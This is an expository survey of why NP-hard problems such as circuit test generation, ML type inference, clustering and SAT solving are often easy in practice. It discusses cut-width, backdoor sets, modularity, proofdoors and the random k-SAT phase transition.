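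### Testing circuits for faults

Manufacturers test each chip for defects, such as a wire stuck at 0 or 1. To detect a stuck wire, they need an input for which the faulty circuit and a working one give different outputs. Finding such an input, or showing that there is none, is NP-complete. Yet in 1979 the engineers Williams and Parker claimed that in practice the time this takes grows only with the cube of the circuit's size.

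In *Why is ATPG easy?*, Prasad, Chong and Keutzer (1999) set out to explain why automatic test pattern generation (ATPG) is easy in practice. They first confirmed that it was. They generated about 11,000 SAT formulas, some with more than 15,000 variables, from two collections of benchmark circuits. A solution to each formula was an input that would reveal one particular fault. A solver settled over 90% of the formulas in less than a hundredth of a second each, and its time on the others grew roughly with the cube of their size.

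The proposed explanation is *cut-width*, a relative of treewidth. If a circuit's components are placed in a row, the width of that ordering is the largest number of wires that cross any gap between neighbours. The circuit's cut-width is the smallest width that any ordering achieves. When a solver sets the variables from left to right, the part it has already set can affect the rest only through the wires that cross the gap between them. If few wires cross, only a few different problems can remain on the right, however many components are on the left. A solver that records which of these it has already failed to solve never has to search the same one twice.

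Prasad and colleagues proved that a simple solver of this kind takes time at most proportional to

$$n \cdot 2^{2kW},$$

where $n$ is the number of variables, $W$ the width of the ordering and $k$ the largest number of components that any one signal feeds. They also showed that searching for a fault involves a circuit at most about twice as wide as the original. So if cut-width grows no faster than the logarithm of a circuit's size, finding tests takes polynomial time. Tree-shaped circuits meet this condition, and so do circuits whose signals split and rejoin only within small blocks.

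Prasad and colleagues had to test by measurement whether real circuits meet this condition, because designers don't usually have the shape of the wiring in mind. They estimated cut-width, since computing it exactly is another NP-complete problem. Across 57 benchmark circuits, a logarithmic curve fitted the estimates better than a straight line or a power of the circuit's size. They got the same result on much larger artificial circuits, but this adds little independent evidence because they had set the generator to imitate the benchmarks' wiring.

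They also left out three circuits. One seemed degenerate to them, with over 3,800 components and only one output. They omitted the other two, C3540 and C6288, because of limitations in the procedure for estimating cut-width. C6288 is a multiplier made of a square grid of adders. The cut-width of a grid grows roughly with the square root of its size, much faster than the logarithm. The sample therefore lacks a circuit that was especially likely to break the pattern.

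Even a logarithmic cut-width would not account for the speed engineers observe. If each signal feeds at most two components and the width is exactly $\log_2 n$, the bound on running time is $n^5$, or $n^9$ if the width is twice that. The solver's actual time grew roughly as $n^3$ on the slower formulas and was negligible on the rest. Prasad and colleagues identified a reason the time might not be exponential, but something else must also be speeding up the solver.

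They rejected the argument that the test formulas must be easy because they belong to a class of random formulas that is easy on average. The formulas in that class have similar proportions of variables, clauses and clause lengths, but the test formulas may be a small part of the class, so its average doesn't establish whether they are easy.

### Types in ML

In the programming language ML and its descendants, programmers rarely have to state an expression's type. The compiler works out the types and rejects any program in which they clash. People who worked with these languages long believed, wrongly, that this takes polynomial time. According to Harry Mairson, in *Deciding ML Typability is Complete for Deterministic Exponential Time* (1990), they believed this because the compilers were fast in practice.

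A short program shows the problem. Let $x_0$ be the function that returns its argument. Its type is $t \to t$, meaning it takes a value of some type $t$ and returns a value of the same type. Let $x_1$ be the pair $(x_0, x_0)$, let $x_2$ be $(x_1, x_1)$, and so on. ML allows each use of a defined name to have its own type, so the type of $x_1$ is a pair made of $t \to t$ and $u \to u$, and the type of $x_2$ contains four such function types, each with its own letter. The number doubles with each definition, so the type of $x_{30}$ contains more than a billion. Because the letters all differ, the compiler can't save space by storing one copy and referring back to it.

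A variant grows even faster. Let $x_1$ now be the function that turns any value $y$ into the pair $(y, y)$. Let $x_2$ apply $x_1$ twice, let $x_3$ apply $x_2$ twice, and so on. Then $x_2$ produces 4 copies of its input, $x_3$ produces 16, and $x_5$ produces 65,536. When Mairson ran the version with five definitions on a workstation, the compiler used over two minutes of processor time and printed 173 pages of a single type before the output was cut short.

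Mairson proved that even checking whether an ML program has a type, without writing the type out, is hard. He showed how to translate any computation that takes exponential time into an ML program that has a type exactly when the computation accepts its input. Some problems solvable in exponential time provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so ML typing has none either. This result is stronger than NP-hardness because it would hold even if P equalled NP.

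ML users saw many fast compilations and inferred that type inference was easy, which was true of the programs they wrote but not of the problem in general. Pottier and Rémy, in *The Essence of ML Type Inference*, attribute the compilers' speed to two features of those programs. Their types usually stay small, and their definitions are never deeply nested. McAllester (2003), in *A Logical Algorithm for ML Type Inference*, gave an algorithm that runs in time almost exactly proportional to $dn$, where $n$ is the length of the program and $d$ measures the depth of that nesting, as long as the program's types stay within fixed limits of complexity.

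The algorithm's speed is proved, but McAllester could only argue that $d$ will not exceed 5 in practical programs, even with hundreds of layers of modules. The claim is plausible because programmers have to understand the values their programs handle, and would have no use for one whose type fills 173 pages. ML also lets them give a complicated structure a short name. But Pottier and Rémy note that some programs do have large types, as do some of OCaml's object-oriented features, and that these put more strain on compilers.

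Programmers might also have learned to avoid whatever the compiler handles badly. If someone writes a program with an enormous type, waits ten minutes for it to compile and then rewrites it, only the second version survives. The lower bound and the fast algorithm don't show whether this happens or whether programmers never think of such programs.

### Designers who know why their design works

Control-flow graphs, circuits and types each required a separate theorem. A more general argument would start from the fact that designers understand what they make. A reader of *SAT Solvers*, signing as "kunal", suggested that a programmer has a simple reason for believing a program is correct, and concluded that "a human has a short proof in mind". If such a short proof exists, it may not be surprising that a computer can find one.

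Even when a formula has a short proof, a computer may have no efficient way to find it reliably. CDCL solvers are basically confined to a system of reasoning called resolution. In *Automating Resolution Is NP-Hard* (2019), Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas that have a resolution proof of polynomial length from formulas whose shortest resolution proof is nearly exponential. If an algorithm could always find a resolution proof in time polynomial in the length of the shortest one, you could run it on any formula for as long as it would need if a short proof existed, then check whether it had finished. That would solve the NP-hard problem in polynomial time, so no such algorithm exists unless P = NP.

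This refutes the argument as a general principle, but it is another worst-case theorem. Atserias and Müller built their formulas to encode statements about the proofs of other formulas, and no programmer would produce one by accident. The proofs designers have in mind may be much easier to find than short proofs in general.

A designer's reason why a problem has no solution may also fail to translate into a short resolution proof. For example, the pigeonhole formulas obviously have no solution because there are more pigeons than holes, but that argument depends on counting, which resolution cannot do concisely.

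The commenter claimed that a short proof exists, but also expected that setting a few variables would make everything else easy. *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (Hemaspaandra and Williams, 2012) discusses the same idea under the name of a *backdoor set*, a set of variables such that, whichever values they take, a fast method can settle the rest of the formula without guessing. If you know a backdoor set of ten variables, you have at most 1,024 cases to check.

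If you know only that a small backdoor set exists, you could try every set of that size. With three variables out of 10,000, there are about 170 billion sets with eight cases each, which is a lot of work but possible. With ten variables, there are about $3 \times 10^{33}$ sets, so the solver needs some way of guessing which variables matter. A programmer can help with this. The comment mentioned that a few annotations are often enough to give a verifier the reason a program is supposed to work, and then the verifier only has to check a proof instead of finding one.

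Hemaspaandra and Williams suspect that small backdoor sets come from the way people design complex systems, and that explaining them might require axioms from social science. Random formulas don't generally have small backdoor sets. For some natural choices of fast method, nearly every random formula of a standard kind needs a backdoor set whose size is proportional to the number of variables. Finding out whether industrial formulas have small ones requires measurement.

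A second trace of human design is repetition. A chip contains many copies of the same module, and an airline's timetable applies the same few rules to hundreds of routes. The resulting formulas are long but have short descriptions, and this repetition doesn't guarantee that they are easy. Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable, given only a compact description of it, is complete for NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP. A moderately fast algorithm for all highly compressible formulas would imply that NEXP equals EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Theorists consider this unlikely. The pigeonhole formulas are highly repetitive too. Lipton made the same point with the cipher AES, which has a very regular circuit but which SAT solvers fail to break.

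Hemaspaandra and Williams end by raising a concern about backdoor sets. If all the systems that engineers verify have this much structure, theory would predict that engineers are missing many designs that are more efficient or more secure. Designs that are easy to check may be a small fraction of what people could build, and people may be accepting worse designs because they are easier to check.

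### Clustering when it matters

There is a similar argument about problems that people choose rather than design. One example is clustering, which means sorting data into groups of similar items, such as customers with similar habits. In a common version, *k-median*, you pick $k$ of the data points as centres and assign every point to its nearest centre, aiming to minimize the total distance between points and their centres. Finding the best centres is NP-hard, but people cluster data all the time.

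In a 2012 paper, *Clustering Is Difficult Only When It Does Not Matter*, Amit Daniely, Nati Linial and Michael Saks argued that if data fall into clear groups, an algorithm can often find them efficiently. If the data have no such groups, the best clustering may be hard to find, but there is no reason to want it. This is the posing filter stated as a mathematical conjecture that the data sets worth clustering are the easy ones.

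To prove anything, one has to define "clear groups". Yonatan Bilu and Linial proposed the idea that the best solution should survive small errors in the data, and Pranjal Awasthi, Avrim Blum and Or Sheffet adapted it to clustering. Let $d(x,y)$ be the distance between points $x$ and $y$, and let $\alpha$ be a number greater than 1. The data are *$\alpha$-perturbation-resilient* if, for every function $d'$ with

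$$d(x,y) \le d'(x,y) \le \alpha\, d(x,y) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y,$$

there is only one best clustering under $d'$, and it is the same as the best clustering under $d$. In other words, an adversary may stretch each distance separately by any factor up to $\alpha$ without changing the answer.

The condition is more demanding than it looks, because it requires every point to be more than $\alpha$ times as far from every other centre as from its own. Suppose instead that a point $p$ belongs to the centre $c$, and that another centre $c'$ is at most $\alpha$ times as far from $p$ as $c$ is. The adversary can stretch every distance by $\alpha$ except the one between $p$ and $c'$. All the distances inside each cluster grow by the same factor, so the centres stay where they were. But $p$ is now at least as close to $c'$ as to $c$, so moving it to $c'$ would not increase the total.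 The original clustering is then no longer the only best one, which contradicts resilience.

By 2015, researchers had efficient algorithms for $\alpha$ of about 2.4, and in 2017 Haris Angelidakis, Konstantin Makarychev and Yury Makarychev lowered this to 2. If the data points are houses along a straight road and two cluster centres are 10 kilometres apart, $\alpha = 2$ requires the middle third of the road between them to have no houses, and $\alpha = 2.4$ requires an empty stretch of about four kilometres. One house halfway between the centres makes the data fail the condition, even if the other ten thousand are close to a centre.

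There isn't much room to relax or tighten the requirement. Shalev Ben-David and Lev Reyzin studied the weaker condition that each point is more than $\alpha$ times as far from every other centre as from its own. They proved that k-median remains NP-hard under this condition for any $\alpha$ below 2. They also showed that the problem becomes trivial once $\alpha$ reaches $2+\sqrt{3}$, or about 3.7, because every point is then closer to all the members of its own cluster than to any point outside it, and almost any algorithm would find the groups.

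The machine learning theorist Shai Ben-David reviewed these results in *Clustering Is Easy When ... What?* (2015). He argued that to support the thesis of Daniely and his colleagues, a condition should permit an efficient algorithm, be reasonable to expect of the data people care about, and be testable on a given data set. He concluded that the existing theorems fell short because they required groups to be much better separated than one can expect of real data. Resilience is also awkward to test, since its definition refers to the best clustering, which is what the user is trying to find.

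The critique does not refute the thesis, because data with moderately clear groups may well be easy to cluster, even though nobody has proved it. But the thesis also assumes that people don't care about data without clear groups, which is doubtful. A retailer who wants five mailing lists will split the customers into five groups even if the customer data form one continuous cloud. A defender of the thesis could reply that any sensible split would do for this purpose. If so, the retailer has solved a different, easier problem without finding the optimal clustering.

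Each of these theorems identifies a structure that is sufficient to make a problem easy, but does not establish how often that structure occurs or whether it explains a solver's speed. A solver could be fast on a circuit with large cut-width for a reason nobody has described yet. A theorem is safer to apply when its condition is easier to check. Anyone can search a C program for the word "goto", but the evidence on the cut-width of real circuits comes from estimates on 57 benchmarks, and the evidence that practical ML programs avoid deep nesting comes mostly from experience.

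## What measurements of industrial instances show

Researchers have collected and measured the formulas that engineers give to SAT solvers, because no theorem like Thorup's covers the whole range of them. Much of this work starts from a version of Simon's idea, in which people build complicated things out of modules, the formulas describing them inherit the modules, and a solver is fast because it can deal with one module at a time. If so, industrial formulas should be modular, and the more modular ones should take less time to solve.

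### Communities and hubs

To look for modules, researchers turn a formula into a network with a node for each variable and a link between any two variables that share a clause. A *community* is a group of variables with many links among themselves and few to the rest. *Modularity* measures how well a network divides into communities. The score of a given division is

$$Q=\sum_{i}\left(e_i-a_i^2\right),$$

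where $e_i$ is the fraction of all links that lie inside community $i$, and $a_i$ is the fraction of all link ends that belong to its variables. If someone paired up the link ends at random, about $a_i^2$ of the links would fall inside community $i$, so the score counts only the links beyond that. Suppose there are ten equal communities and 90% of the links stay inside one. Then each $e_i$ is 0.09, each $a_i$ is 0.1, and $Q$ is 0.8. The modularity of a network is the highest score that any division achieves. Finding the best division is NP-hard, so researchers use fast methods that find a good one.

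*Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (Ansótegui, Bonet and colleagues, 2016) found that most application formulas have high modularity and that random formulas have very little. In other fields, networks with clear communities usually have a modularity between 0.3 and 0.7. *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (Zulkoski, Martins and colleagues, 2017) reported an average modularity of 0.75 for application formulas and 0.14 for random ones.

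Industrial formulas also have hubs, variables that occur far more often than most. In a large random formula with three literals per clause and 4.25 clauses per variable, most variables occur about 12.75 times. Ansótegui and colleagues report that in most industrial formulas, the share of variables that occur $k$ times is roughly proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$ for some constant $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ were 3, variables with 100 occurrences would be a thousand times rarer than variables with 10. Networks with this pattern are called *scale-free*. A solver cannot always settle the rest of such a formula by guessing its hubs. Li, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas*, point to random formulas with similarly uneven occurrences that have no resolution proof of polynomial length.

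Industrial formulas have the expected structure, but it's less clear that solvers use it in the expected way. Ansótegui and colleagues found that the clauses a solver learns usually connect variables from different communities, so the original communities gradually dissolve during the search. This doesn't fit well with the idea that a solver finishes one community and moves on to the next, unless the new clauses summarize what it has learned about a community.

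### Predicting how long a solver takes

Low treewidth guarantees that a fast algorithm exists, but industrial formulas with lower treewidth are not always solved faster. Mateescu (2011), in *Treewidth in Industrial SAT Benchmarks*, examined 287 of the 292 industrial formulas from the 2009 SAT competition. Computing their exact treewidth was infeasible, so he calculated a lower and an upper bound for each. For several formulas that the winning solver had failed to settle in 10,000 seconds, the upper bound was smaller than the lower bound for some that it had settled. Although the bounds are loose, these unsolved formulas must have had lower treewidth than those solved ones. Among the solved formulas, the bounds hardly rose with solving time.

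Another candidate was backdoors, which Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman introduced in 2003. The backdoor sets described earlier, which work whichever values the variables take, are *strong* backdoors. A *weak* backdoor needs only one setting of its variables from which a fast method can reach a solution, so only satisfiable formulas have one. The fast method is usually *unit propagation*, which works out the values that a guess forces on other variables. Many satisfiable industrial formulas have weak backdoors containing about 1% of their variables. However, in a formula with 100,000 variables, such a backdoor has 1,000 variables and $2^{1000}$ possible settings, which is too many to try.

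Zulkoski and colleagues compared several of these measures on 7,085 formulas. They couldn't obtain a useful bound on the size of strong backdoors, so they defined a variant for CDCL solvers. It is a set of variables such that a CDCL solver, with learning and restarts, can settle the formula while guessing only those variables. They then fitted models to predict the logarithm of the solving time. The table gives each model's $R^2$, the fraction of the variation it accounts for, with the number of formulas in brackets.

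| Information in the model | Application formulas | Agile formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers of variables and clauses | 0.03 (1,237) | 0.84 (4,968) |
| Those numbers and treewidth | 0.05 (1,180) | 0.91 (4,968) |
| Those numbers and communities | 0.06 (982) | 0.86 (4,968) |
| Those numbers and weak backdoors | 0.04 (299) | 0.54 (464) |
| Those numbers and CDCL backdoors | 0.14 (420) | 0.87 (2,828) |
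| Best combination of five measures | 0.29 (420) | 0.93 (2,828) |

The agile formulas all come from SAGE, a program that searches software for bugs. Their size alone predicts most of the variation in solving time, which leaves little for structure to explain. The application formulas come from many sources, and neither their size nor their communities predict much of the variation. Even the 0.29 is probably too high, because the researchers tried every set of five measures and reported the best. The rows also cover different formulas, so small differences between rows mean little.

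An earlier study found a much stronger link between communities and solving time, but Zulkoski and colleagues note that it pooled application, crafted and random formulas. Pooling can produce a correlation by itself. If random formulas are slow to solve and have low modularity, while application formulas are fast to solve and have high modularity, modularity will correlate with solving time across the pool even if the two are unrelated within each group.

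Li and colleagues got better predictions by following Simon's essay more closely. They cite it for the observation that the systems people develop tend to be hierarchical, and they repeatedly divided each community into smaller ones until no further division raised the modularity. They then computed 49 measures of these hierarchies, including how many links run between the largest communities and how big the smallest communities are. A model using these measures reached an $R^2$ of 0.83. Pooling different kinds of formulas doesn't account for all of this, because a separate model for verification formulas still reached 0.74. The model for cryptographic formulas reached only 0.48.

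The model was fitted to a narrow sample, though. Li and colleagues started with 10,869 formulas, removed those that the solver settled almost instantly or failed to settle in 5,000 seconds, and fitted the model to 1,880 formulas of intermediate difficulty. This excluded the almost instantly solved formulas, which the claim that real problems are easy is largely about, and the formulas that timed out, which are the best evidence against it. Some of the verification formulas also describe the same system over different numbers of steps, so a model may do well partly because the formulas it is tested on closely resemble those it was fitted to.

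### Modular formulas that are still hard

Modularity alone can't guarantee that a formula is easy. Joining ten copies of any hard formula, each with its own variable names, produces a long formula that has a solution exactly when the original does. Each copy is a community with no links to the others, so the modularity is at least 0.9. A quick algorithm for highly modular formulas would therefore give one for all formulas. Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016) proved a general version of this result in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* that also covers several other ways of scoring communities.

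Nobody would build such a formula in practice, so Mull and colleagues also studied a random generator that Jesús Giráldez-Cru and Jordi Levy had designed to imitate industrial formulas. It divides the variables into communities of equal size, then places each clause inside one community with probability $p$ and otherwise spreads it across several. Mull and colleagues proved that nearly all large formulas of this kind that have no solution require exponentially long resolution proofs, so any CDCL solver needs exponential time on them. Their proof requires the number of communities to grow more slowly than the tenth root of the number of variables. The tenth root of a million is about 4, so the theorem mainly concerns formulas with a few very large communities.

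In their experiments, solving time still grew exponentially when there were many more communities, but the size of each community affected it far more than the size of the formula. When communities had about 270 variables each, formulas with 165,000 variables took only about three times as long as formulas with 3,000. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect with their own generator, where enlarging the smallest communities from 15 variables to 20 raised the solving time from about 5 seconds to more than 5,000.

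Industrial formulas typically have small communities at the bottom of their hierarchies, which may be why the theorem does not apply to them. Small communities do not guarantee that a formula is easy either, since Li and colleagues constructed hard formulas with good values on their measures. They call these constructions highly contrived, and take that as a sign that a good hierarchy excludes far more hard formulas than high modularity does.

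Modularity could also help a great deal in practice without contradicting the theorem. Mull and colleagues point out that it might reduce the time from something like $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps to $2^{\sqrt[4]{n}}$. Both are exponential in the theorem's broad sense, but with 10,000 variables the first is about $10^{30}$ steps and the second is 1,024.

### Multipliers and proofdoors

Digital multipliers are among the most regular things engineers build. The simplest kind is a grid of identical cells that add up partial products, as in long multiplication. To verify one, an engineer can give the same numbers to a second circuit and use a SAT solver to check whether the outputs can ever differ. The second circuit can be the same multiplier with its inputs swapped, in which case the formula is satisfiable only if $xy \neq yx$ for some $x$ and $y$. Multipliers have long had a reputation for being too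 hard for SAT solvers, which suggests that a modular, repetitive design is not enough to make a circuit easy to check.

Researchers had conjectured that these formulas have no short resolution proofs, which would have explained the difficulty. But in 2019 Beame and Vincent Liew found short proofs for several kinds of multiplier, so a solver could in principle finish quickly if it guessed well. *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh, 2026) generalizes the method behind these proofs.

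A *proofdoor* is a way of refuting a formula piece by piece while carrying forward only a summary of the earlier pieces. For example, a formula might encode the claim that a lamp is on after 1,000 steps in a circuit where the lamp starts off and nothing can switch it on. You can refute this by going through the steps in order, remembering after each one only that the lamp is still off.

A proofdoor divides the clauses of an unsatisfiable formula into chunks $A_1, \dots, A_k$, with a summary $I_j$ after each chunk $A_j$ except the last. Each summary is a list of clauses, which logicians call an *interpolant*. It must follow from $A_j$ and the previous summary, mention only variables that also occur in later chunks, and contradict those later chunks. Every unsatisfiable formula has a proofdoor, because the whole formula can serve as a single chunk, so the question is how small the parts can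 be.

Singh and colleagues proved that a formula with $n$ variables and a proofdoor has a resolution proof of length at most proportional to

$$n\cdot 3^{\,w+s}\cdot k\cdot c.$$

Here $c$ is the largest number of clauses in a summary, and $w$ is the largest *pathwidth* of a chunk. Pathwidth is like treewidth, except that the bags must form a line. Each clause in a summary may depend on at most $s$ clauses in the previous summary, and the last summary may have at most $s$ clauses. A proofdoor is *small* if $c$ and $k$ grow no faster than $n$, and $w$ and $s$ grow no faster than $\log n$. For example, the bound is about $n^{6.2}$ when $c = k = n$ and $w = s = \log_2 n$.

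They also proved that a CDCL solver can refute any formula with a small proofdoor in polynomial time if it always makes the right guesses. The theorem doesn't cover real solvers, which choose their guesses by rules of thumb. Singh and colleagues showed that no algorithm can always decide whether a family of formulas has resolution proofs of polynomial length, so no measure of this kind can sort all families into easy and hard ones.

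In one of their examples, the designer's modules are a suitable way to divide the proof. The formula encodes the negation of $a + b = b + a$ for floating-point numbers, in a simplified adder that handles only positive inputs. The adder compares the exponents, shifts one number to align it with the other, adds them, and rounds the result. The chunks follow these stages, and the summaries are statements that matching wires in the two copies of the adder carry the same values. The formula therefore has a small proofdoor even though its pathwidth is large.

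For multiplication, dividing the formula between the two multipliers, which are the obvious modules, requires a very large summary at that point. The summary has to distinguish right products from wrong ones for every pair of inputs, and Singh and colleagues proved that this takes exponentially many clauses. If the chunks for one multiplier come last, the summary before them needs at least $2^n$ clauses for $n$-bit numbers, or more than four billion for 32-bit numbers. The short proof instead uses narrow strips, each about $\log n$ columns wide, that cut across both multipliers, and compares the multipliers' outputs digit by digit. These strips differ from the modules people used to build the circuit.

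### Hardware from a single collection

Proofdoors might also explain which industrial formulas are easy. In *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, Shimin Zhang and colleagues tested this on 766 circuits from a collection of hardware verification problems. They asked whether each circuit could first reach a forbidden state after $K$ steps, for each $K$ from 1 to 100. The formula for each $K$ contains $K$ linked copies of the circuit's single-step rule. They stopped early if the circuit reached a forbidden state or the solver ran out of time, then fitted curves to the solving times.

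Solving time grew linearly with the size of the formula for 333 circuits, polynomially but faster than linearly for 268, and exponentially for 148. The other 17 had too few data points. Nearly one in five of these engineered circuits therefore looked exponentially hard to check, at least within the range tested. Much of the circuits' apparent ease also depends on the solver. With an older kind of backtracking solver that doesn't learn clauses, time grew linearly for only 169 circuits and exponentially for at least 236.

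None of the older measures separated the linear circuits from the exponential ones. Modularity was high in both groups, and the ratio of clauses to variables was similar. Treewidth can't explain the difference either. Links run only within a step or between neighbouring steps, so treewidth stays bounded as steps are added, and a method based on it would take time proportional to the number of steps for every circuit.

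Proofdoors did better. The summaries the researchers computed usually stayed small for the linear circuits and grew exponentially for most of the exponential ones. The researchers also checked whether the solver had in effect learned the summaries in order. With one way of computing the summaries, it had done so perfectly for 102 of the 133 linear circuits where the check finished, and for 7 of the 18 exponential ones. With another, the numbers were 41 of 48 and 3 of 4. These last two rates are similar, and four circuits are too few to support a conclusion. The size of the summaries is therefore stronger evidence for proofdoors than the order in which the solver learned them.

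The summaries are also hardest to compute for the exponential circuits. With the first method, the check timed out for 53 of 71 exponential circuits, compared with 109 of 242 linear ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that large summaries probably make formulas slow both to solve and to analyse, in reply to the possible objection that they were just measuring difficulty in another way. They also acknowledge that some of the exponential circuits might have a small proofdoor that they didn't find.

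One circuit is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that modular design explains ease. Its solving time grew linearly for even numbers of steps and exponentially for odd numbers, and the size of its summaries followed the same pattern. Its modules were the same in both cases, and only the number of steps the researchers asked about differed.

### Formulas that had already passed the filters

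All of these studies used formulas that had already passed the posing and engineering filters, so they can't measure what share of all practical problems is easy. Google's single model of its data centres, for example, would not be among the application formulas.

Some measurements add a further filter. To find the CDCL backdoors, Zulkoski and colleagues had to run a solver until it finished and then trace which variables it had needed. They obtained results for only 420 of 1,238 application formulas. Their best model for application formulas therefore covers only formulas that the solver could finish.

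Selection can also hide a real effect. Among professional basketball players, height poorly predicts who scores the most, although tall people are much more likely to become professionals. Likewise, if engineers rework every design that is too tangled to check, the remaining designs will all be fairly modular. Modularity will then poorly predict their solving times, even if it is what makes them checkable. The low figures for application formulas are therefore weaker evidence against the engineering filter than they seem.

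A strong correlation wouldn't show that design causes ease either. The software that turns a circuit into a formula writes a few short clauses for each component that mention only the wires attached to it. This favours local links whether or not the designer was thinking in modules. And if Simon was right that natural systems are often nearly decomposable too, formulas about things nobody designed might have the same structure.

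Zhang and colleagues isolated one of these causes, the way a formula is written down, by changing it and leaving the rest alone. They shuffled the clauses and the order of the literals inside them in formulas from the linear circuits, occasionally also swapping a variable with its negation. The circuits and the questions about them stayed the same, but the solving time rose by 738% on average. The solver had been benefiting from the order in which another program happened to write the clauses.

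## What experiments with constructed instances show

Industrial formulas reach researchers after an unknown amount of filtering. Researchers who construct their own formulas know exactly how they chose them, and can change the selection rule to see how the solver's performance changes. *Faster Random k-CNF Satisfiability* (2019) describes two possibilities that such experiments can help distinguish. Most formulas might be easy, with a small "hard core" that gives SAT its reputation for difficulty, or most might be hard, with an "easy core" of structured formulas that people happen to care about.

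### Random formulas that anyone could solve

In 1979 the computer scientist Allen Goldberg analysed how long a simple backtracking method takes on random formulas. He built each clause by including each variable with probability $p$, its negation with probability $p$, and otherwise neither. For any fixed $p$, the average running time grew only polynomially with formula size. When $p$ is 1/3, all formulas with a given number of variables and clauses are equally likely, so the result seemed to apply to SAT as a whole. According to *A History of Satisfiability*, some people still regarded it as definitive ten years later. The physicist Lenka Zdeborová recounts that some computer scientists in the 1980s tended to think all NP-complete problems were easy on average (Zdeborová (2008), in *Statistical Physics of Hard Optimization Problems*).

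In 1983 John Franco and Marvin Paull traced the result to the way Goldberg drew his formulas. Suppose $p = 1/3$ and a coin toss sets each of 100 variables. For each variable, a clause has a one in three chance of containing the literal that the toss made true. The clause fails only if it contains none of the 100 true literals, which has probability $(2/3)^{100}$. Even if the formula has 1,000 clauses, coin tosses made without reading it will fail to satisfy it only about once in 400 trillion attempts.

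Making $p$ much smaller doesn't help, because the formula then usually contains an empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. Only a narrow band of settings produces many formulas that are neither trivially satisfiable nor trivially contradictory. By 1997, researchers had largely abandoned the model, and theorists had found algorithms with polynomial average time for nearly every setting of it. *A History of Satisfiability* calls this result "rather disturbing", since people with practical applications often found SAT extremely difficult.

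Franco and Paull also tried a rule in which every clause has the same number of literals. For a clause of three, you pick three variables at random and negate each with probability one half. On these formulas, Goldberg's method almost always takes exponential time. This showed that Goldberg's conclusion depended on his rule, in which the literals were independent. That independence made the model convenient to analyse, but it also made the clauses very long. The result doesn't quite prove that Franco and Paull's formulas are hard, because the method had to describe all the solutions of a formula, not just find one.

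### The critical ratio

In the early 1990s, two groups looked for hard instances. Peter Cheeseman, Bob Kanefsky and William Taylor (1991) studied problems such as colouring random networks. Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992), in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, observed that random formulas often seem surprisingly easy, and showed that they can be hard with the right distribution and parameters. The important parameter is the ratio of clauses to variables.

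Suppose a formula has 200 variables and every clause has three literals. With 400 clauses, nearly every such formula has an enormous number of solutions, and a solver finds one with little backtracking. With 2,000 clauses, hardly any formula has a solution, and the solver runs into a contradiction after a few guesses, wherever it starts. At around 850 clauses, about half the formulas have a solution. The clauses rule out almost every assignment, but the solver may have to make many guesses before it reaches a contradiction. The median solving time therefore rises and then falls as the number of clauses grows, which researchers call the *easy-hard-easy pattern*.

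The change from satisfiable to unsatisfiable is abrupt. *Random k-SAT*, by Achlioptas and Moore, describes early experiments in which almost all formulas with fewer than 4.1 clauses per variable had a solution, and almost none with more than 4.3 did. The transition narrows as the number of variables grows. Later estimates put the critical ratio at about 4.27.

The second "easy" in the name is relative. In 1988 Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved that at any fixed ratio above about 5.5, nearly all random formulas are unsatisfiable, but every resolution proof of this is exponentially long. A CDCL solver therefore needs exponential time even at a ratio of 10, but the time grows slowly enough there that formulas of the size people tested in 1992 were easy to solve.

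The share of hard formulas can be close to zero or close to one, depending on a single number the experimenter sets. A claim that most formulas are easy, or that most are hard, is therefore incomplete without the rule that produced them.

### Rare exceptions among the easy formulas

A sample can be misleading even when the rule and the ratio are fixed. In *Easy problems are sometimes hard*, Gent and Walsh (1994) used Goldberg's model but replaced all the empty and one-literal clauses, so that clauses had about 3.6 literals on average. They drew 1,000 formulas with 100 variables at each of many ratios and counted the branches that a backtracking method explored. The median never exceeded 9 branches, but the slowest formula took 9,471. It came from a ratio of 2.6, where 99.4% of the formulas had solutions. At a ratio of 4, where the median was highest, the slowest formula took only 623 branches.

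The slowest of the 1,000 formulas with 150 variables and a ratio of 2.6 took 981,018 branches, which alone raised the group's average by about 981 branches. An observer would have called the group very easy based on its median but hard based on its mean.

Gent and Walsh then examined an even worse case. A simpler version of the method took more than 350 million branches and about a week of computing to solve a single formula of 100 variables, more than it needed for a thousand random formulas from the hard region combined. The program's first guess left a formula with no solution, and it spent all but one of its branches establishing this, although a proof with only two branches existed. Gent and Walsh shuffled the clauses and renamed the variables many times, and in more than half of the shuffled versions, the program found a solution on its first branch.

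Such formulas also occur when all clauses have three literals, but they are much rarer. To find them, Gent and Walsh drew 100,000 formulas of 50 variables at each ratio. The slowest formula at a ratio of 2, where every formula they drew had a solution, took 98,996 branches, compared with 1,238 for the slowest at a ratio of 4.5. Someone who tried 1,000 formulas at a ratio of 2 would probably have met none of the hard ones and would have reported in good faith that these formulas are easy. This mistake can occur without any selection in which problems are posed or which results are reported. In a companion paper, *The Hardest Random SAT Problems* (1994), Gent and Walsh found regions of similarly variable difficulty in formulas that encode colouring problems.

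Modern solvers are less vulnerable to an unlucky first guess because they restart and keep the clauses they have learned. The shuffling experiment suggests that restarts should help a great deal, but this protection may weaken as formulas grow. For the hardest formula with 250 variables, Gent and Walsh shuffled the unsolvable part that remained after a wrong guess in the same way. This part also had a proof with two branches, but the program found a proof within 1,000 branches in only 7% of the shuffled versions.

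### A computer search for hard formulas

In *Hard Instances on Demand*, Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei (2026) searched for hard instances of SAT and three other problems instead of waiting for them to turn up at random. They argue that experimenters too often use random instances when they have no real data, and that a paper about a new algorithm should also report the hardest instances that an automatic search can find for it.

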